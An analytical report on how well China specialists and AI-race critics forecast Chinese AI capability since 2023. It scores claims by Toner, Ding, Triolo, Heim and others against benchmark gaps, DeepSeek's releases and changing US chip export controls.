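# How well China specialists have forecast Chinese AI capability since 2024

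## The dispute and how its forecasts can be checked

The United States and China produce nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence, and observers have disagreed for years about how far apart the two countries are. Some of the disagreement is technical, but much of it is political, because estimates of Chinese AI influence American decisions about regulating AI companies and selling chips to China. China specialists have played a large part in the argument. Especially since 2024, they have made public claims, a few of them quite exact, about how good Chinese AI was and would become. Enough time has passed to check many of those claims against events.

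### The race narrative and its critics

In the race narrative, the United States and China compete to reach advanced AI first, and the winner gains lasting dominance. The official American version appears in the White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, which describes a "race to achieve global dominance" and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap the economic and security benefits. In many versions, the finish line is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly any mental task a person can. *The Myth of the AI Race*, a Foreign Affairs essay against the narrative, describes it as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor."

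Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American worry about Chinese AI to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon invoked that worry. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition could leave American firms behind Chinese ones. The Biden administration later feared that the first country to reach AGI would hold an irreversible advantage, and it tried to slow China by cutting off its access to advanced chips. The Trump administration still speaks of a "race" but has put more emphasis on getting the rest of the world to run on American technology.

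The AI race narrative is often used to argue against regulation. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) cites, for example, a senator who wanted to outrace China instead of imposing European-style rules, and the head of an industry group who defended a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as important in the race.

Critics of the race care how good Chinese AI is because it affects the case for regulation. If China is far behind, a law that delays American companies by a few months does the United States little harm, and fear of China is a weak reason to leave AI unregulated. Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) made that case in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in Foreign Affairs. An online essay, *Regulate or Compete?*, similarly concludes that the American lead and the risks of AI both seem large enough to justify guardrails, even if they stifle some innovation.

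If China instead keeps pace whatever Washington does, no lead lasts long enough to dominate anybody, and sprinting achieves little. Graylin argued along these lines in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* in spring 2026, estimating that the gap had shrunk to two to three months, from earlier estimates of 12 to 14, while the United States kept tightening its chip rules. Arbel and Tokson attribute short leads to AI know-how leaking through published papers, downloadable models, hiring, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. They concede that some technological leads last. For decades, few have been able to make stealth aircraft or the machines that print the finest chips, but those leads depend on factories and manufacturing skill that nobody can copy from a paper.

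The two arguments depend on opposite facts but support much the same policy. We therefore can't infer what someone expected of Chinese AI from the label "race critic", and the critics as a group made no single forecast that can be checked. A critic can also move from the first argument to the second as Chinese models improve without being inconsistent. Supporters of an American lead can similarly adapt their argument. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American AI company, calls the chip rules "incredibly successful" but also warns that Chinese laboratories are not far behind. It reconciles these claims by attributing the small gap to talent, loopholes and distillation.

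Some critics use neither argument. Kyle Chan, a technology analyst at the Brookings Institution, argues in *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) that Chinese policymakers mainly want to put AI to work in factories, hospitals and government offices, and are much less interested in AGI. That may well be right, but it is a claim about intent, which needs different evidence from a claim about capability. This report scores only capability claims, so it also leaves out claims about diffusion, the spread of a technology through the wider economy. Ding separates diffusion from the capacity to produce new advances in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, and a country can do well at one while lagging in the other.

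### Who counts as a specialist, and who as a critic

A China specialist here means an analyst whose work rests on Chinese-language sources, fieldwork or long study of China's technology sector. Chan qualifies through his research on Chinese technology at Brookings' China center, and Graylin through 35 years of helping American companies build technology businesses in China. The label describes how an analyst came to know the subject and does not imply that the analyst was right.

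Executives at Chinese laboratories are harder to classify. Few people know Chinese AI better, but they count as non-specialists because the definition covers only analysts, and they are participants with investors, customers and officials to consider. Their disclosures about their own models and chips serve mostly as evidence for checking other people's claims.

A race critic is anyone who has publicly argued against the race narrative's premise that the winner gains lasting dominance, or against using the narrative as a reason to avoid regulation. A critic can still want the United States to do well. The writer Dan Wang counts as one because, in remarks quoted by the Lowy Institute, he rejects the idea that whoever builds superintelligence first gains a decisive advantage, though he also sets out what America should do to come out ahead. Anthropic does not count, because it argues in its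 paper that an advantage in computing power compounds into "a durable lead in AI itself," even though it also complains there that the word "race" gives a false impression of a finish line.

Each forecaster therefore has two labels, one for whether they specialize in China and one for whether they criticize the AI race, and neither implies the other. Arbel and Tokson, for example, are law professors who criticize the race but don't specialize in China. If the two labels were combined, readers could mistake a race critic's bad forecast for a failure of China expertise, or a good forecast for a success of that expertise.

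### Models, benchmarks and chips

Most of the claims concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, and requires large numbers of specialized chips. Running the finished model for customers also requires chips.

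A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models. The result of a comparison depends heavily on which benchmarks it includes. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi-K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) pointed out that Kimi-K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12, and that the list had no cybersecurity tests and little serious mathematics. Benchmark comparisons also leave out models that companies keep private. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports a warning that the true gap may be widening, since American companies hold back many of their models.

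Chinese developers, by contrast, have mostly published their models' weights. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas a closed model stays on its owner's computers and customers see only its answers. R. David Edelman, Chan's fellow guest on the Brookings program, compares a closed model to eating at a restaurant and an open one to getting the recipe. Open weights make forecasts easier to check because outsiders can test the model themselves without relying on the company's own figures.

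American export controls limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department issued the first broad set on October 7, 2022. Officials said they wanted to "maintain as large of a lead as possible," an aim that Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls on Semiconductor and Supercomputer Items* (2022) traces to a speech by Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser.

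The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how the rules have changed since 2022. The 2022 rules covered the leading chips of Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, and Nvidia then designed slower versions for China. The Commerce Department restricted those in 2023, and Nvidia designed another, the H20. In 2024 the department added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. In 2025 it first required a license for the H20, then approved sales on condition that the U.S. government receive 15% of the proceeds.

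A larger loosening came in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the more powerful Nvidia H200 from presumed denial to case-by-case review and capped shipments to China at half of the volume sold for use in the United States. Graylin notes, however, that Beijing required its own approvals, and that remarks by the US commerce secretary suggested no H200 had gone to China by that spring.

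Chinese companies that could not legally buy cutting-edge Nvidia chips could still rent time on them, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware abroad* explains. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a 132-page rule against such rentals at overseas data centers. The rule also requires new licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

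These changes to the controls make some forecasts hard to judge. An analyst who wrote in 2024 that the controls would hold China back was writing about the controls in force then, and could not have known which chips Washington would allow two years later.

### Two ways to measure the gap

"China is six months behind" can mean two things, which scaling01 distinguishes. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the capability the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capability.

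In an invented example, an American laboratory scores 50 on a test in January and 70 in July, while a Chinese laboratory scores 50 in July and 70 the following May. In July the backward-looking gap is six months, because the American laboratory had scored 50 in January. The forward-looking gap, also measured from July, is ten months, because the Chinese laboratory needs until May to reach 70. The two gaps are equal only if the Chinese laboratory takes as long to go from 50 to 70 as the American one did. In July, analysts can only forecast the forward-looking gap, and they can't measure it until the Chinese laboratory reaches 70 in May.

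The difference is just as large with real models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for general capability that the research group Epoch AI fits from many benchmarks, scaling01 estimated that Kimi-K3 was about four to five months behind, looking back. Looking forward, scaling01 expected in the same analysis that Chinese models would need roughly nine to eleven months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to selected partners that April. Two commentators could therefore have reported gaps of "five months" and "most of a year" in the same week, and both would have read the data correctly. The gap also depends on the index. On a rival index from the firm Artificial Analysis, the backward-looking gap was only about a month and a half. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

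When forecasters do not specify which gap they mean, the scoring assumes the backward-looking one, which scaling01 describes as the usual sense.

### Four kinds of claim and five verdicts

Many statements that circulate as forecasts are estimates of the present. When Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China's top models lagged the American frontier, meaning the most capable models available, by "several months or more," he was describing the gap that month. An estimate of the present should be compared with measurements for the day the analyst made it, including measurements published later. Accurate estimates are useful, but making them takes a different skill from forecasting. An analyst can be right that China is two years behind and badly wrong about how long that will last.

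A claim that Chinese AI will reach a stated capability by a stated date is a forecast in the strict sense. For example, on the trend line that scaling01 fitted, Chinese models would match the Mythos Preview score around March 2027.

A claim about which country will lead is harder to check because it depends on the progress of both. China could improve faster than anyone expected and still not overtake the United States. The Decoder reported that Justin Lin, while leading Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20%. A forecast stated as a probability is also difficult to check because one outcome cannot show whether the probability was right.

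The specialists' reasons are judged separately from their forecasts, because a forecast can come true for a cause its author never considered, or fail because of some other development even though the reasoning was sound. Chan says that export controls slow Chinese laboratories by limiting their computing power. Graylin doubts that denying chips can preserve an American lead.

The verdicts are as follows.

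| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Held | The evidence for the relevant date agrees with the claim as worded |
| Partly held | The direction was right but the size or timing was clearly off, or only one part of a compound claim came true |
| Failed | The evidence for the relevant date contradicts the claim |
| Not yet due | The date in the claim falls after December 2026 |
| Too vague to score | The claim has no usable date or measure, or fits almost any outcome |

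Each forecast is judged by its original wording, regardless of later clarifications. An error of a month or two in a gap estimate does not count against a forecaster, because two respected indexes can differ by more than three months on the same model. A hedged forecast can still be judged if some outcome would have proved it wrong. "Several months or more" has no upper limit, but it would have been wrong if Chinese models had drawn level. Edelman's remark on the Brookings program that the American lead might be three, six or 18 months, depending on whom one asks, is too vague to judge this way.

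The verdicts do not give a hit rate for China specialists or race critics, because the forecasts were chosen from the public record for being specific or influential enough to be worth checking, not sampled at random from everything specialists have said. Striking predictions are quoted more often, especially after they turn out very well or very badly, while cautious analysts who decline to give a number leave little to score. Several claims may also come from one person or repeat one widely shared estimate, in which case they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

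## Forecasts that Chinese AI was overrated

A June 2023 article in Foreign Affairs provides context for the skeptical statements of 2024. In it, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding wrote that Chinese language models trailed their international competitors by "years, not months." Toner and Ding both still cited the article in 2024, and critics cited it against Toner in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled OpenAI's.

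Ding's own skepticism predated ChatGPT. In *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, Vanian (July 2019) reported that Ding, then at Oxford, considered China's AI prowess exaggerated. Ding noted that researchers outside China cited American patents and papers more often than the many Chinese ones that people offered as evidence of China's lead. He also doubted that China's huge population meant a huge workforce of AI specialists. These were good objections to the way people measured Chinese AI at the time, but they had little bearing on how fast Chinese laboratories could learn to build large language models, which became the main question only later.

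### The Foreign Affairs article

Toner studied Chinese AI while living in Beijing before helping found Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019. Xiao and Ding published a survey of Chinese language models two months before the article. All three count as China specialists, and also as race critics because the article argued for regulation.

The view they opposed had prominent backers. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned the Senate that regulation might slow American companies enough for China to make faster progress. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was contradicting the head of her own company. Her seat also gave her an unusually early view of American progress. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board* (2025), she recalled seeing a demonstration of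 GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, about nine months before its release.

Much of the article's evidence consisted of Chinese models that had disappointed. WuDao 2.0, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released in 2021, had impressed Western journalists because it had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3. Toner, Xiao and Ding explained that the figure meant little because it was the total for several models whose predictions WuDao 2.0 combined. Baidu had presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with prerecorded examples, and early users found that it struggled with basic math and translation. These cases show that observers had fallen for hype, but they are weaker evidence of how far behind the best Chinese laboratory was. A country can produce several overpraised models and one very good one, and the article does not mention DeepSeek.

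Chinese AI researchers told the authors that Chinese models were "at least two or three years behind" the best American ones, "perhaps even more." The authors did not say how many researchers they had asked or what the researchers were comparing. People inside Chinese laboratories presumably knew their own models well, but they may have had different American models in mind, or different ideas of what being behind meant. The authors attributed the figure of two to three years to these researchers, but later wrote in their own voice that China trailed by "years, not months."

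### A shorter estimate from Ding

Ding gave a different figure the same month in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk. The interviewer suggested that Chinese models were perhaps a year behind, rather than five or ten. Ding agreed but gave a somewhat larger number, saying that Chinese laboratories had matched GPT-3 on various benchmarks "about one and a half to two years later."

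The two estimates overlap only at two years, which is the top of Ding's range and the bottom of the range in his own article, which also allowed for a longer lag. Anyone quoting "what the skeptics said in 2023" can therefore choose a figure from 18 months to more than three years, all from Ding or his coauthors.

The figures may differ partly because Ding's measures how long Chinese laboratories took to match GPT-3, while the other measures how far behind they were when the article appeared in June 2023. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in mid-2020, so Ding's figure puts the Chinese equivalents between the end of 2021 and mid-2022. If Chinese models had made no progress after that, they would have been three years behind in June 2023, even though the laboratories had matched GPT-3 in under two years.

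That is a strong assumption, though. Ding later wrote that Chinese laboratories released more than 100 large language models in the first half of 2023, and it would be odd if none improved on the models of 2021. A simpler explanation is that the two figures had different sources. The longer one came from conversations, and the shorter one from a report in which Ding compared release dates and benchmark results.

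Both estimates relied on the GPT-3 generation of models, and Ding's did so explicitly. The article compared Chinese work with GPT-3 and with two Google and DeepMind models from 2022, PaLM and Chinchilla, but not with GPT-4, which had been out for less than three months. Ding's report covered only the period up to the end of 2022. He told Asterisk that he had reviewed 26 Chinese models without finding anything like InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of using human feedback to make a model's answers more helpful, but that he might have missed something more recent. Because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Ding's data covered almost nothing that Chinese companies built in response to it.

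### What can be checked in the article

The Foreign Affairs article contains several claims of different kinds, so calling the whole article right or wrong is too crude.

| Claim | Wording | Kind of claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the lag | "at least two or three years behind"; "years, not months" | Estimate of the present | Comparisons of Chinese and American models as of June 2023 |
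| No Chinese surge | China "does not appear poised to surge ahead" | Forecast without a date | Whether China overtook the United States or, on a stricter reading, closed the gap quickly |
| Dependence on foreign research | Chinese progress "would likely decelerate" if innovation slackened elsewhere | Conditional forecast | Chinese progress during a slowdown abroad |
| Room for improvement | Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner" | Possibility, with no date or probability | None that could contradict it |

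The estimate that China was two or three years behind is the most exact of these claims and the one most often mistaken for a forecast. It described the lag at the time of writing, with no prediction that the lag would be the same in 2025. A small gap in 2025 could mean that the gap had shrunk or that the original estimate was too high.

The claim about a surge is harder to interpret. It appears in a passage about whether regulation would slow the United States enough to let China pass, so "surge ahead" there most naturally means taking the lead. A China that drew close without passing would not contradict it. Later, however, the authors told Americans not to fear "an imminent Chinese surge in LLM development" (an LLM is a large language model), and such a surge could happen with China still in second place. Readers therefore had some grounds for thinking the article meant that Chinese models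 would not improve dramatically any time soon. On that reading, rapid catching up would count against the authors, though they did not specify how soon "imminent" was.

The authors illustrated the conditional forecast by likening China to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would slow down if the leaders did. The forecast can be tested only if AI research outside China slows, so a period of fast American progress is not evidence for or against it.

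The full remark, that China might turn a corner and Chinese AI might yet "establish a greater track record of success and innovation," reads like a hedge. It is relevant to how confident the authors were, but it was not a prediction of later Chinese successes, because they gave no reason to expect success and did not say when it might come.

### Ding's Senate testimony, September 2023

Three months later, Ding (2023) went further in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, his written testimony to the Senate intelligence committee on September 19. He quoted the "years, not months" sentence and predicted that "the U.S.'s lead in AI capabilities over China should endure." He advised the senators to "keep calm and avoid overhyping China's AI capabilities."

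This is a plainer forecast than anything in the Foreign Affairs article, since Ding predicts that a present state of affairs will continue. It would be wrong if China took the lead. But Ding did not say how long the lead would last or how large it would be, so the forecast would hold whether the lead was three years or three months. Senators who had just read that China trailed by years could easily have concluded that the gap would stay that large, though Ding did not predict that here.

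Most of the testimony was about diffusion, where Ding thought China was much weaker than in research. He warned that his analysis applied mainly to economic competition and less to other ways AI might affect national security. His remark about the American lead appears in the recommendations and refers to "AI capabilities" in general, so it isn't clear how much he meant the best available models and how much a country's wider ability to use AI.

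The testimony should not count as new evidence that Chinese AI lagged by years, because Ding was quoting his own article. His figures on which chips Chinese developers used came from the same survey with Xiao.

### What the skeptics said in 2024

Toner returned to the subject before a Senate judiciary subcommittee on September 17, 2024. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) dealt mostly with the risks of advanced AI and weak safety practices at American companies. In a closing note on China, she cited her research into the Chinese AI ecosystem and concluded that Chinese developers were "far from being poised to overtake the United States." A footnote referred readers to the 2023 article.

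Senator Josh Hawley asked Toner to expand on the point at the hearing. According to the transcript from Tech Policy Press, she answered that the Chinese were "scrambling to keep up" and that Americans shouldn't treat them as "about to pass us at any moment." She mentioned China's economic troubles, its own AI rules and its limited access to chips.

Toner still said China was behind, as she had in 2023, but no longer indicated how large the gap was. She gave no figure in years or months either time. Her new wording could be true with a much smaller gap than her old wording allowed, since a country six months behind may also be far from overtaking the leader, at least if the leader keeps advancing. The new wording would have looked wrong if a Chinese company had taken the lead soon afterward.

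Toner may have left the number out because she no longer believed it, but the testimony gives no sign of that. Her statement was about another subject and had only one paragraph on China, and the footnote cited an article that still contained the old estimate. She also told senators that there was no agreed scientific method for comparing the capabilities of different AI models, which is a good reason not to give a precise lag, whatever she expected of China.

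Ding moved further in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, an essay online by early December 2024. He wrote that some Chinese laboratories had recently released models with "stronger performance on certain benchmarks than their strongest Western competitors." He mentioned a leaderboard that tests models on many kinds of task, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. He said that China's AI industry had become more competitive in producing new advances, but that its main weakness was in getting businesses to use them.

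That is very different from "years, not months," but Ding did not withdraw the earlier estimate or replace it. He cited the Foreign Affairs article only as an example of how preoccupied the debate had been with whether China could produce its own ChatGPT. His new claim is also hard to check, because he did not name the models and "certain benchmarks" could mean a broad success or a couple of lucky results. The sentence's footnote leads to a survey of public opinion on AI in news in six countries, which does not cover the performance of Chinese models.

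The essay predates DeepSeek's most famous models, V3 (released in late December 2024) and R1 (January 2025). Hindsight about those releases therefore cannot explain why Ding changed his emphasis and acknowledged that Chinese models were becoming competitive.

The record for 2024 is thin, consisting of two statements that Toner made on the same day and one essay by Ding, and the two had already written the 2023 article together. In 2024, neither gave an estimate of China's lag that could be compared with a measurement. Other skeptical specialists may have been more exact, so Toner and Ding should not be taken to speak for all of them. Both still considered China the weaker competitor, and neither repeated the figure of two or three years.

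### Later revisions

In October 2023, a skeptic of Chinese AI was a guest on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. More than a year later, in the comments under a ChinaTalk interview with DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, the skeptic recalled having thought that China "would be lagging for a while" because complying with Chinese regulation was a burden. The skeptic had also felt that Chinese entrepreneurs weren't very motivated to build world-leading models.

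In the commenter's view, the rules had become clearer, and so had the ambition. Liang talked openly about building AGI and hired people who cared more about hard problems than about money. The commenter had never doubted that Chinese engineers could catch up, and thought that reaching a level others had already reached was easier than getting there first. "I wasn't precisely wrong," the commenter writes, because the original view had some nuance, but it is hard for a forecast as vague as "a while" to be precisely wrong. The comment is more useful for its explanation of what the commenter missed than for the forecast, because few forecasters revisit an old opinion unprompted and explain their mistakes.

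Toner's language changed soon after R1. In the Clearer Thinking episode of February 27, 2025, the host assumed that she disagreed with people who thought China was close behind the United States. She replied that the United States was leading and "China is right behind us." She called China a "fast follower" and pointed out that within a few months DeepSeek had nearly reproduced OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

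Toner did not accept that China was therefore about to take the lead. She said people tend to imagine two cars on a racetrack, where the one behind can pull out and pass at any moment. She preferred the image of hikers in a snowy forest, where the first has to find the way and tramples down the snow for the others. The 2023 article had used a cyclist to make a similar point about the advantages of following, as part of an argument that China was years behind. By 2025 Toner was using the idea to explain how China could be only months behind. The comparison fits a gap of either size, so it can't have been her basis for estimating the gap.

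Toner revised her estimate most directly in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, recorded in September 2025 and published that November. The host, Rob Wiblin, reminded her of her earlier estimate of two or three years and asked what she would say now. "I think that's clearly not right anymore," she answered, and gave a new estimate of "something like six to 12 months, probably."

Explaining her estimate, Toner said the smallest gap she knew of was three months, between OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and DeepSeek's R1. "I was surprised," she said. But she also cited an argument by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, that the first reasoning models used little computing power and would be the easiest to reproduce. OpenAI had previewed its next reasoning model, o3, in December 2024, and as far as Toner knew, no Chinese company had shown anything as sophisticated in the nine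 months since. She thought she might have to lengthen her estimate if the wait continued.

Toner's three months was the time Chinese companies had taken to catch up in one case, and her nine months was a minimum for another case in which they had not yet caught up. Both figures concern the forward-looking gap, and a backward-looking measurement from the same month could well give a different number. She added that the comparison was murky anyway, because OpenAI was selling a complete product that could use other software tools, while DeepSeek and Alibaba released models for others to build on.

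Toner attributed the old estimate to "some Chinese investors and folks over there," but the article had attributed it to Chinese AI researchers. The difference matters because an investor is further from the technical work and may have other reasons for talking a company up or down. Toner was speaking from memory two years later, so the 2023 text is better evidence of the original claim. Both she and Wiblin left out "at least" and "perhaps even more," so the figure they discussed was milder than the one in the article.

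With the word "anymore", Toner conceded that the estimate no longer described the gap in September 2025, which almost nobody would dispute, but not that it had been wrong in June 2023. She also stood by the article's main argument about regulation and said that people who now saw no gap at all were overstating their case.

By April 2026 other specialists were also estimating the gap in months. Chan's "several months or more" is close to Toner's revised range. Toner testified in the Senate again on April 22, at a hearing about Chinese theft of American technology. According to CSET (2026), she described how Chinese AI companies had used distillation against leading American ones and recommended ways to counter such threats while preserving the American advantage.

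## Forecasts that Chinese AI was underrated

Several analysts warned Americans not to count on a long lead before DeepSeek's R1 prompted Toner to change her language. Most 2024 warnings were vague about when China would catch up and which company would do it. Warnings after R1 were more precise, but by then forecasters could see a Chinese model that rivaled OpenAI's.

### Warnings before DeepSeek-V3

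Triolo and Schaefer (2024) made an early and rather cautious forecast on June 27, 2024, in *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024*, a survey of the industry for the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American research institute. They called the next six to nine months critical and predicted that in that time Chinese models would "score higher on benchmarks and compare more favorably with global leaders." They did not specify how much the gap would narrow by the deadline, late March 2025, so even a slight narrowing would have satisfied the forecast.

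Triolo and Schaefer were gloomier about the longer term. They thought stockpiled Nvidia chips, together with Chinese ones, would be enough to train most models, especially smaller ones, for another 12 to 18 months. But American companies were building clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which Triolo and Schaefer considered "largely out of reach" for Chinese companies. They expected the chip shortage to push Chinese developers to innovate "at a different rate" from Western ones, presumably a slower one. They thought Chinese developers would stay competitive mainly by building on models that Meta and other foreign companies gave away.

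Triolo and Schaefer also listed the start-ups at the center of Chinese generative AI: Zhipu AI, MiniMax, Baichuan AI, Moonshot AI, 01.AI, StepFun and Model Best. DeepSeek was not on the list.

Two months later Hodan Omaar made a more sweeping claim in *How Innovative Is China in AI* (2024), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Omaar wrote that American efforts to hold back Chinese AI were "unlikely to succeed" and that it was "only a matter of time" before China caught up with the United States, if not passed it. In the press release, *China May Soon Be the Top AI Innovator in the World* (2024), she said that the United States "may soon find itself in the position of copying China" if the trend continued. According to the release, China also had models that exceeded those of its global peers, but Omaar wrote in the report that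 American models currently outperformed Chinese ones.

Omaar's main evidence on models was SuperCLUE, a benchmark of Chinese-language ability. Between April and June 2024, the top American score rose from 79 to 81 and the top Chinese score from 73 to 77, narrowing the gap from six points to four. That is a small change over two months on one test, and a test in Chinese may well overstate Chinese developers' relative ability. DeepSeek's V2 model scored 76 in June, level with models from Zhipu and SenseTime. Omaar mentioned DeepSeek as a newcomer to the leaderboard, but on who might challenge OpenAI, she reported that some experts favored Zhipu and another saw no clear leader.

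She gave no date for China's catching up. The following month, Atkinson (2024) predicted in a wider ITIF study, *China Is Rapidly Becoming a Leading Innovator in Advanced Industries*, that in many industries where China had not yet pulled ahead, its companies would probably equal or surpass Western ones "within a decade or so." This forecast runs to about 2034 and covers advanced industry in general, so it is of little use as a forecast of language models in particular.

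One forecast from that autumn pointed the other way. On October 14, Kevin Xu, founder of the technology newsletter Interconnected, published *The US-China AI Gap Widens in 2026* (Xu 2024), which linked the widening to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The headline commits Xu to a direction and a year, but not to a measure of the gap.

In November, ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* introduced the interview with Liang Wenfeng that later drew the skeptic's comment, and called his company, DeepSeek, "the Chinese AI lab to watch." It gave fairly detailed reasons. A preview version of R1 had beaten OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning benchmarks. DeepSeek had redesigned parts of the standard architecture to make its models cheaper to run, and was funded entirely by a hedge fund that Liang also ran. It had also started the price war of May 2024, and Triolo and Schaefer had named ByteDance, Alibaba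 and Tencent as participants in that war.

Liang was less optimistic than the introduction. He said people in China often spoke of a gap of one or two years with the United States, but that the real gap was between originality and imitation. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times the computing power of the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed one doubling to weaker model designs and training methods, and the other to getting less out of the same data.

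Ding noticed DeepSeek at about the same time. In *ChinAI #291*, an issue of his newsletter of translations from Chinese, he recommended the Liang interview and described DeepSeek as one of the Chinese companies that had "really impressed lately." The remark fits the change of emphasis in his essay of that December. A year before making it, Ding had told senators not to overhype China's capabilities, so not everyone who spotted DeepSeek early had thought China underrated.

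These statements varied widely in how specific they were. ChinaTalk and Ding named DeepSeek but did not say what it would achieve or when. Triolo and Schaefer gave a timeframe of months but overlooked DeepSeek. Omaar's warning was general, and a claim that something is only a matter of time can never be proven wrong because it sets no deadline.

### Estimates and deadlines after R1

The boldest estimate came on January 21, 2025, the day after DeepSeek released R1. In *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race*, an essay in MIT Technology Review, Graylin and Triolo wrote that the capability gap between the leading American and Chinese models had "essentially disappeared," and that Chinese developers were getting nearly equal results with a small fraction of the computing power. They had probably written most of the essay before R1 came out, when DeepSeek's V3 was the newest evidence.

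This was a considerable change for Triolo. Seven months earlier, he and Schaefer had expected the chip shortage to become a growing problem for Chinese developers. Now he and Graylin argued that access to large amounts of computing power no longer gave the United States the lasting advantage that many had expected.

Gregory Allen directs an AI center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. In *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which CSIS published on March 7, he wrote that American firms were still ahead and would probably be the first to build AGI. But he thought it unrealistic to count on a lead longer than "a year or two," however strict the US made its chip export controls.

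That sets a generous upper limit on the lead and no lower limit. Allen judged DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024, which put China roughly half a year behind when R1 appeared. The lead could have doubled and still been only about a year. It is also unclear which lead he meant. The sentence comes under a heading about the race to AGI, so he may have meant how much sooner American firms would reach AGI, which nobody can check until someone builds it.

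Allen was vaguer in Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*, where he said that China "could absolutely catch up if the United States falls off its game." This forecast depends on an American failure and does not indicate how likely he thought that was.

Lennart Heim, who led research on computing power at a RAND technology-policy center, made the plainest forecast of the period. His essay *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, which ChinaTalk published on April 29, 2025, opened with the prediction that "China will likely match U.S. AI model capabilities this year." The prediction includes both a level of capability and a deadline, the end of 2025.

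Heim did not define "match," but he wrote about Chinese models closing the gap "on benchmarks" and about DeepSeek narrowing it on leaderboards and model rankings. The natural test is therefore whether a Chinese model reached the top American scores by the end of the year. He appears to have been less sure by the end of the essay, where he wrote that China "may" achieve competitive individual models in 2025. ChinaTalk's editors gave the essay an unhedged title, while RAND republished it as *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), which implies less than parity.

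Heim argued that a country with far fewer chips can still concentrate enough of them to make one excellent model, since even American companies spend only a fraction of their computing power on training their best models. The shortage would instead limit how many experiments China could run and how many customers it could serve. He estimated that the United States had roughly ten times as much computing power as China and could use correspondingly more AI across its economy.

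Heim therefore expected parity but did not consider it very important. He called the narrow gap on benchmarks "neither permanent nor strategically decisive," and thought export controls might hurt Chinese developers more as training runs grew. He also warned that if a Chinese model drew level, Washington might conclude that the controls had failed and abandon them, which he considered a profound mistake. As a supporter of the controls, he had good reason to predict parity early and in public, so that it would not come as a shock.

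Nine days later, Recorded Future, an American company that analyzes security threats, published a more conservative estimate. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) put Chinese models three to six months behind American models and said the gap was shrinking. The figure rests largely on Elo scores, which rank models from head-to-head comparisons, much as chess ratings rank players.

The company's analysts also considered China's official goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and judged the country "unlikely to sustainably surpass" the United States by then. They expected China to be a close second, with its models possibly ahead at times or in some sectors. Because of the word "sustainably", China could take the lead for a few months in 2028 and lose it again without contradicting the forecast. The analysts assumed that American AI would keep up its current pace. They were judging funding,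 talent and adoption as well as models, so a test of models alone would cover only part of the forecast.

Kyle Chan's best-known warning is harder to interpret as a forecast about AI. On May 19, 2025, when Chan was a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton, the New York Times published his essay "In the Future, China Will Be Dominant. The U.S. Will Be Irrelevant." The Sinica Podcast's *On Kyle Chan's NYT Op-Ed* pointed out that Chan had probably not chosen the headline, which sounds like an extreme forecast. A passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kyle Chan's Op-Ed ominously warns* (2025) is about China's industrial policy and its "Manhattan Project-style focus" on high-tech industries in general, and contains no estimate of the gap in AI or date for closing it.

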